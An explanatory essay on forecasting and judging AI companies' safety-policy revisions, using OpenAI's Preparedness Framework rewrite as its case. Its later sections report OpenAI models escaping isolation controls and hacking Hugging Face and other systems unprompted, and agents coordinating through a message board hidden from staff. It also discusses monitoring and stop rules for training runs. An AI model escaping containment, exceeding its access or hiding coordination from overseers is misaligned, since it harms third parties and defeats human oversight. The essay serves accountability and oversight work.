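In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts. In its common form, the *Brier score* is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one reviewer gives a 20% chance that a company will restore a dropped test by the end of the year, and another gives 60%. If the company doesn't restore it by then, the first reviewer scores 0.2² = 0.04 and the second scores 0.6² = 0.36.

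| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Reviewers who exaggerate their confidence can expect a worse (higher) score. Someone who believes the chance is 60% can expect a score of 0.24 if they say 60% (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36), and 0.33 if they say 90%.

A handful of scores is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose the true chance of each event is 60%, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 20%. It takes about 24 independent forecasts before the gap between their scores is twice its typical random error. If the second forecaster always says 70% instead, it takes nearly 400. Reviewers would have to pool their forecasts across many companies and revisions to learn much about anyone's skill.

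The forecast score measures how well the reviewer understands the company. It doesn't measure the quality of the verdict, which depends only on what people could know on the decision date. If a reviewer accepted a looser rule because they trusted the company to build a replacement, and the company keeps failing to do what the reviewer expected, the reviewer's next verdict deserves less weight.

### Why forecast conduct as well as accidents

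Forecasts of rare disasters take far too long to score, even though preventing disasters is the purpose of a safety policy. Suppose one reviewer puts the yearly chance of a severe accident at 1% and another at 0.1%, and the first is right. By the same calculation as before, it would take about 2,000 yearly forecasts to show which reviewer is right.

A company's conduct is easier to check within months. A reviewer can forecast whether a safeguard will be running by a given date, whether the company will publish a promised report, or whether it will answer a particular question. These forecasts are especially useful when the case for loosening a policy depends on a promise.

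A reviewer usually needs to split a promise into separate events before forecasting whether it will be kept. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of them could see the company's internal Slack messages. In September, a reviewer might have given a 60% chance that OpenAI would announce such agreements by the end of November, and a 60% chance that at least one evaluator would be able to read Slack by then. The first forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.16 and, if Von Arx is right, the second would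 have received 0.36. A single forecast that "OpenAI will keep its promise" would have been hard to score without arguing about what the promise meant.

A company's conduct can also mislead, because a company that knows which report its critics are waiting for could publish it on time with nothing useful in it. At least one forecast should therefore concern incidents that the company wants to avoid, preferably ones that happen often enough for the forecast to be scored. The forecast should specify how incidents would become known, because companies don't always disclose them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had failed to disclose it.

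### Imagining that the change has failed

People find it awkward to criticise a plan that their colleagues have nearly finished. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the *premortem* partly to make this easier. The leader tells the group to imagine that the plan has gone ahead and failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading one out until the leader has listed them all. The group uses the list to improve the plan. Because everyone has been asked to find problems, someone who raises one is less likely to seem disloyal.

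In a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which supports a narrower claim. Earlier experiments had not separated the effect of placing an event in the past from the effect of treating it as certain. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington separated the two and found that people explained an event more fully when they took it as certain, whether it lay in the past or the future. Looking back from an imagined future added little by itself. The researchers did not test whether the explanations later proved correct, so Klein's word "correctly" goes beyond their evidence.

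In a premortem, "this change has failed" is therefore a better instruction than "this change might fail". The imagined date probably matters less than the wording.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the whole method in 2010. They asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others wrote a general critique, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or did none of these. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than any of the alternatives did. That is useful if people start out overconfident, as planners often do. But the experiment couldn't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate, and Klein had invented the method they were testing.

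A premortem introduces its own bias, because people tend to find an outcome more likely once they have explained how it could happen. Reviewers should write down their probabilities before the exercise, revise them afterwards if they wish, and keep both sets. They could also spend a few minutes imagining that the change worked and explaining why. The explanations of failure and success often suggest good forecasts. For example, if someone writes that the change failed because nobody built the promised monitoring, the group can forecast whether the monitoring will exist in six months.

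### Who should review

Nobody who knows enough to judge a revision well is likely to be completely independent of the company.

| Reviewer | Access | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Daily practice, drafts and test results in their own area | Pay, shares and careers depend on the company |
| Directors | Nearly anything they ask for, but mostly what executives send them | They must defend revisions they approved |
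| Embedded evaluators | Systems and documents agreed with the company | The company can narrow their access or not invite them back |
| Outside auditors | Whatever the contract allows | The company chooses and hires them |
| Independent researchers and critics | Published documents | Their reputation may rest on what they said before |

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company for a while. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. That can also make a policy revision hard to judge from outside.

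The four organisations OpenAI named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December on OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI had to approve its staff. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. In return, Transluce may say publicly which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

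According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The evaluators may talk to approved employees, but if anyone else contacts them, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could discourage an employee who thinks a policy revision is a mistake from approaching them. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

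Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks all four were good choices but that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Goodfire's role looks to him more like contract work than the others' roles do, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That makes Goodfire look less dependent on OpenAI in one way, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to criticise a client that might later buy it.

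The outside auditors are part of a separate scheme. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. In early December they agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance with the accord by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

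Neither scheme lists reviewing policy revisions among its purposes, but a company could easily add it. For example, a contract could require the auditor to code every revision clause by clause before the board votes, and to file a dated verdict with the board. The auditor would be more independent if the board committee, rather than the executives who proposed the revision, chose it and decided whether to renew its contract.

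Some reviewers should also judge the text without knowing whose it is. An organiser would remove the company's name, model names and terms such as "ASL-3", and label the old and new clauses A and B in random order. The reviewers would say which clause demands more and why, without being able to favour a company they admire or assume that the newer wording is weaker. Experts will sometimes recognise the policy anyway, so each should write down a guess at the company, and the organiser can compare the answers of those who guessed right with the rest. Hiding these details works for comparing the clauses but not for the whole verdict, since a reviewer who doesn't know the company or the date can't judge what the company had learned or how close its models were to a threshold.

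### OpenAI's rewrite and the events behind it

OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework is a good case for recording a judgement in advance, because OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026 but does not appear to have published the new text by early December.

In July, OpenAI tested how well some of its models could hack with their safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that they also hacked four services OpenAI has not named. For months before this, the agents had cooperated by leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. OpenAI's chief scientist,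 Jakub Pachocki, explained in remarks reported by Constantin that the company had left the model that escaped unmonitored because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

The second event concerned Astra, a different model that was unreleased at the time and had no part in the breach. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

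OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The company promised to "evolve" the framework to cover its new safeguards in training and deployment, but gave no date. It stressed to reporters that it was not simply reacting to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

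The record should also note the dispute over the *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. A spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Whichever account is right, it is fair to ask whether the new framework specifies who assesses a model's risks as a whole.

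### Criteria to fix before the text appears

The breach and the Astra results were new information that clearly supports tighter rules on monitoring and isolation, but doesn't obviously support looser ones. The timing calls for some care, because OpenAI is rewriting what it must do when a model reaches its highest threshold just after one did so for the first time. Forlini reports that the existing framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point while it worked out further safeguards.

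OpenAI's practice also seems to have moved ahead of its policy, so comparing the new text only with the April 2025 version would be too generous. If OpenAI turned its August rules into goals, the new text could look stricter than the old framework but be looser than the company's current practice. Some of those rules were already soft. Monitoring is "required" for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release. But OpenAI only "aims" to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff then can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are "expected" to pause the activity.

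In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable, an "aspirational north star". It was working on a framework to codify these practices, which may or may not be the rewritten Preparedness Framework. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

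A reviewer could fix the following tests now.

| Subject | Standard to compare with | The new text is looser if | What could justify that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical threshold for cyberattacks | The April 2025 definition | Astra would no longer meet it | Tests showing that Astra lacks the abilities the old definition was meant to catch |
| Development at Critical | Safeguards needed during development | Development may continue while OpenAI prepares them | Another measure, already running, against the same danger |
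| Monitoring of training | Required for all tool-using runs above a set level of ability | OpenAI chooses which runs to monitor | Evidence that unmonitored runs can't reach other systems |
| Stopping a suspicious run | Staff expected to pause it unless they can rule out a problem within 30 minutes | The limit is longer or missing | A faster automatic stop |

A group running a premortem would probably add a question about the third row. OpenAI failed to monitor the model that escaped because it misjudged what that model could do. A rule that requires monitoring only once a model reaches a certain level of ability could fail the same way, so the group might ask whether the new text also requires monitoring for any model that can run code or reach a network, however weak OpenAI thinks it is.

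### Five forecasts

These forecasts date from 6 December 2026. The probabilities are rough judgements, and other reviewers should write down their own before the text comes out.

| | Forecast | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI publishes a new version of the Preparedness Framework | 31 March 2027 | 60% |
| 2 | The new version requires written safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning runs | Day of publication | 55% |
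| 3 | Astra still counts as Critical for cyberattacks under the new wording | Day of publication | 80% |
| 4 | The changelog lists every change that two independent coders both mark *looser* | 30 days after publication | 20% |
| 5 | The public learns that an OpenAI model in training or testing has entered another organisation's systems without permission, in an incident that began after 6 December 2026 | 31 December 2027 | 35% |

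The second, third and fourth forecasts count only if OpenAI publishes the new version by 30 September 2027. The fourth also requires that the coders find at least one looser clause.

OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, which makes publication by March more likely, but it set no deadline and more than three months have passed. The second forecast is close to even because OpenAI wants such documentation to be required but may prefer to keep the rule in a separate document. The coders would settle it by looking for "must", "will" or "require", and would not count "aim" or "should". The third is high because downgrading Astra would embarrass OpenAI after it announced the model's status so publicly. OpenAI might replace the two thresholds, however, and the coders would then have to judge whether Astra falls in the highest level defined in the new text. The fourth is low because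 OpenAI left several loosened clauses out of its changelog for April 2025.

The fifth forecast is the hardest to estimate because OpenAI has strengthened its controls considerably since July, but its models are also getting better at hacking. The forecast also depends on disclosure, so a year with no reported incident would lower the reviewer's score even if one had happened. A reviewer could add a sixth forecast about whether OpenAI would be the first to report such an incident.

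If no new framework has appeared by 31 March, the first forecast will score 0.36. The April 2025 framework would still apply, so the delay alone would not be erosion. But while the August safeguards are only in blog posts and internal procedures, OpenAI can relax them without revising its framework, and outsiders may have no new text to compare with the old one.
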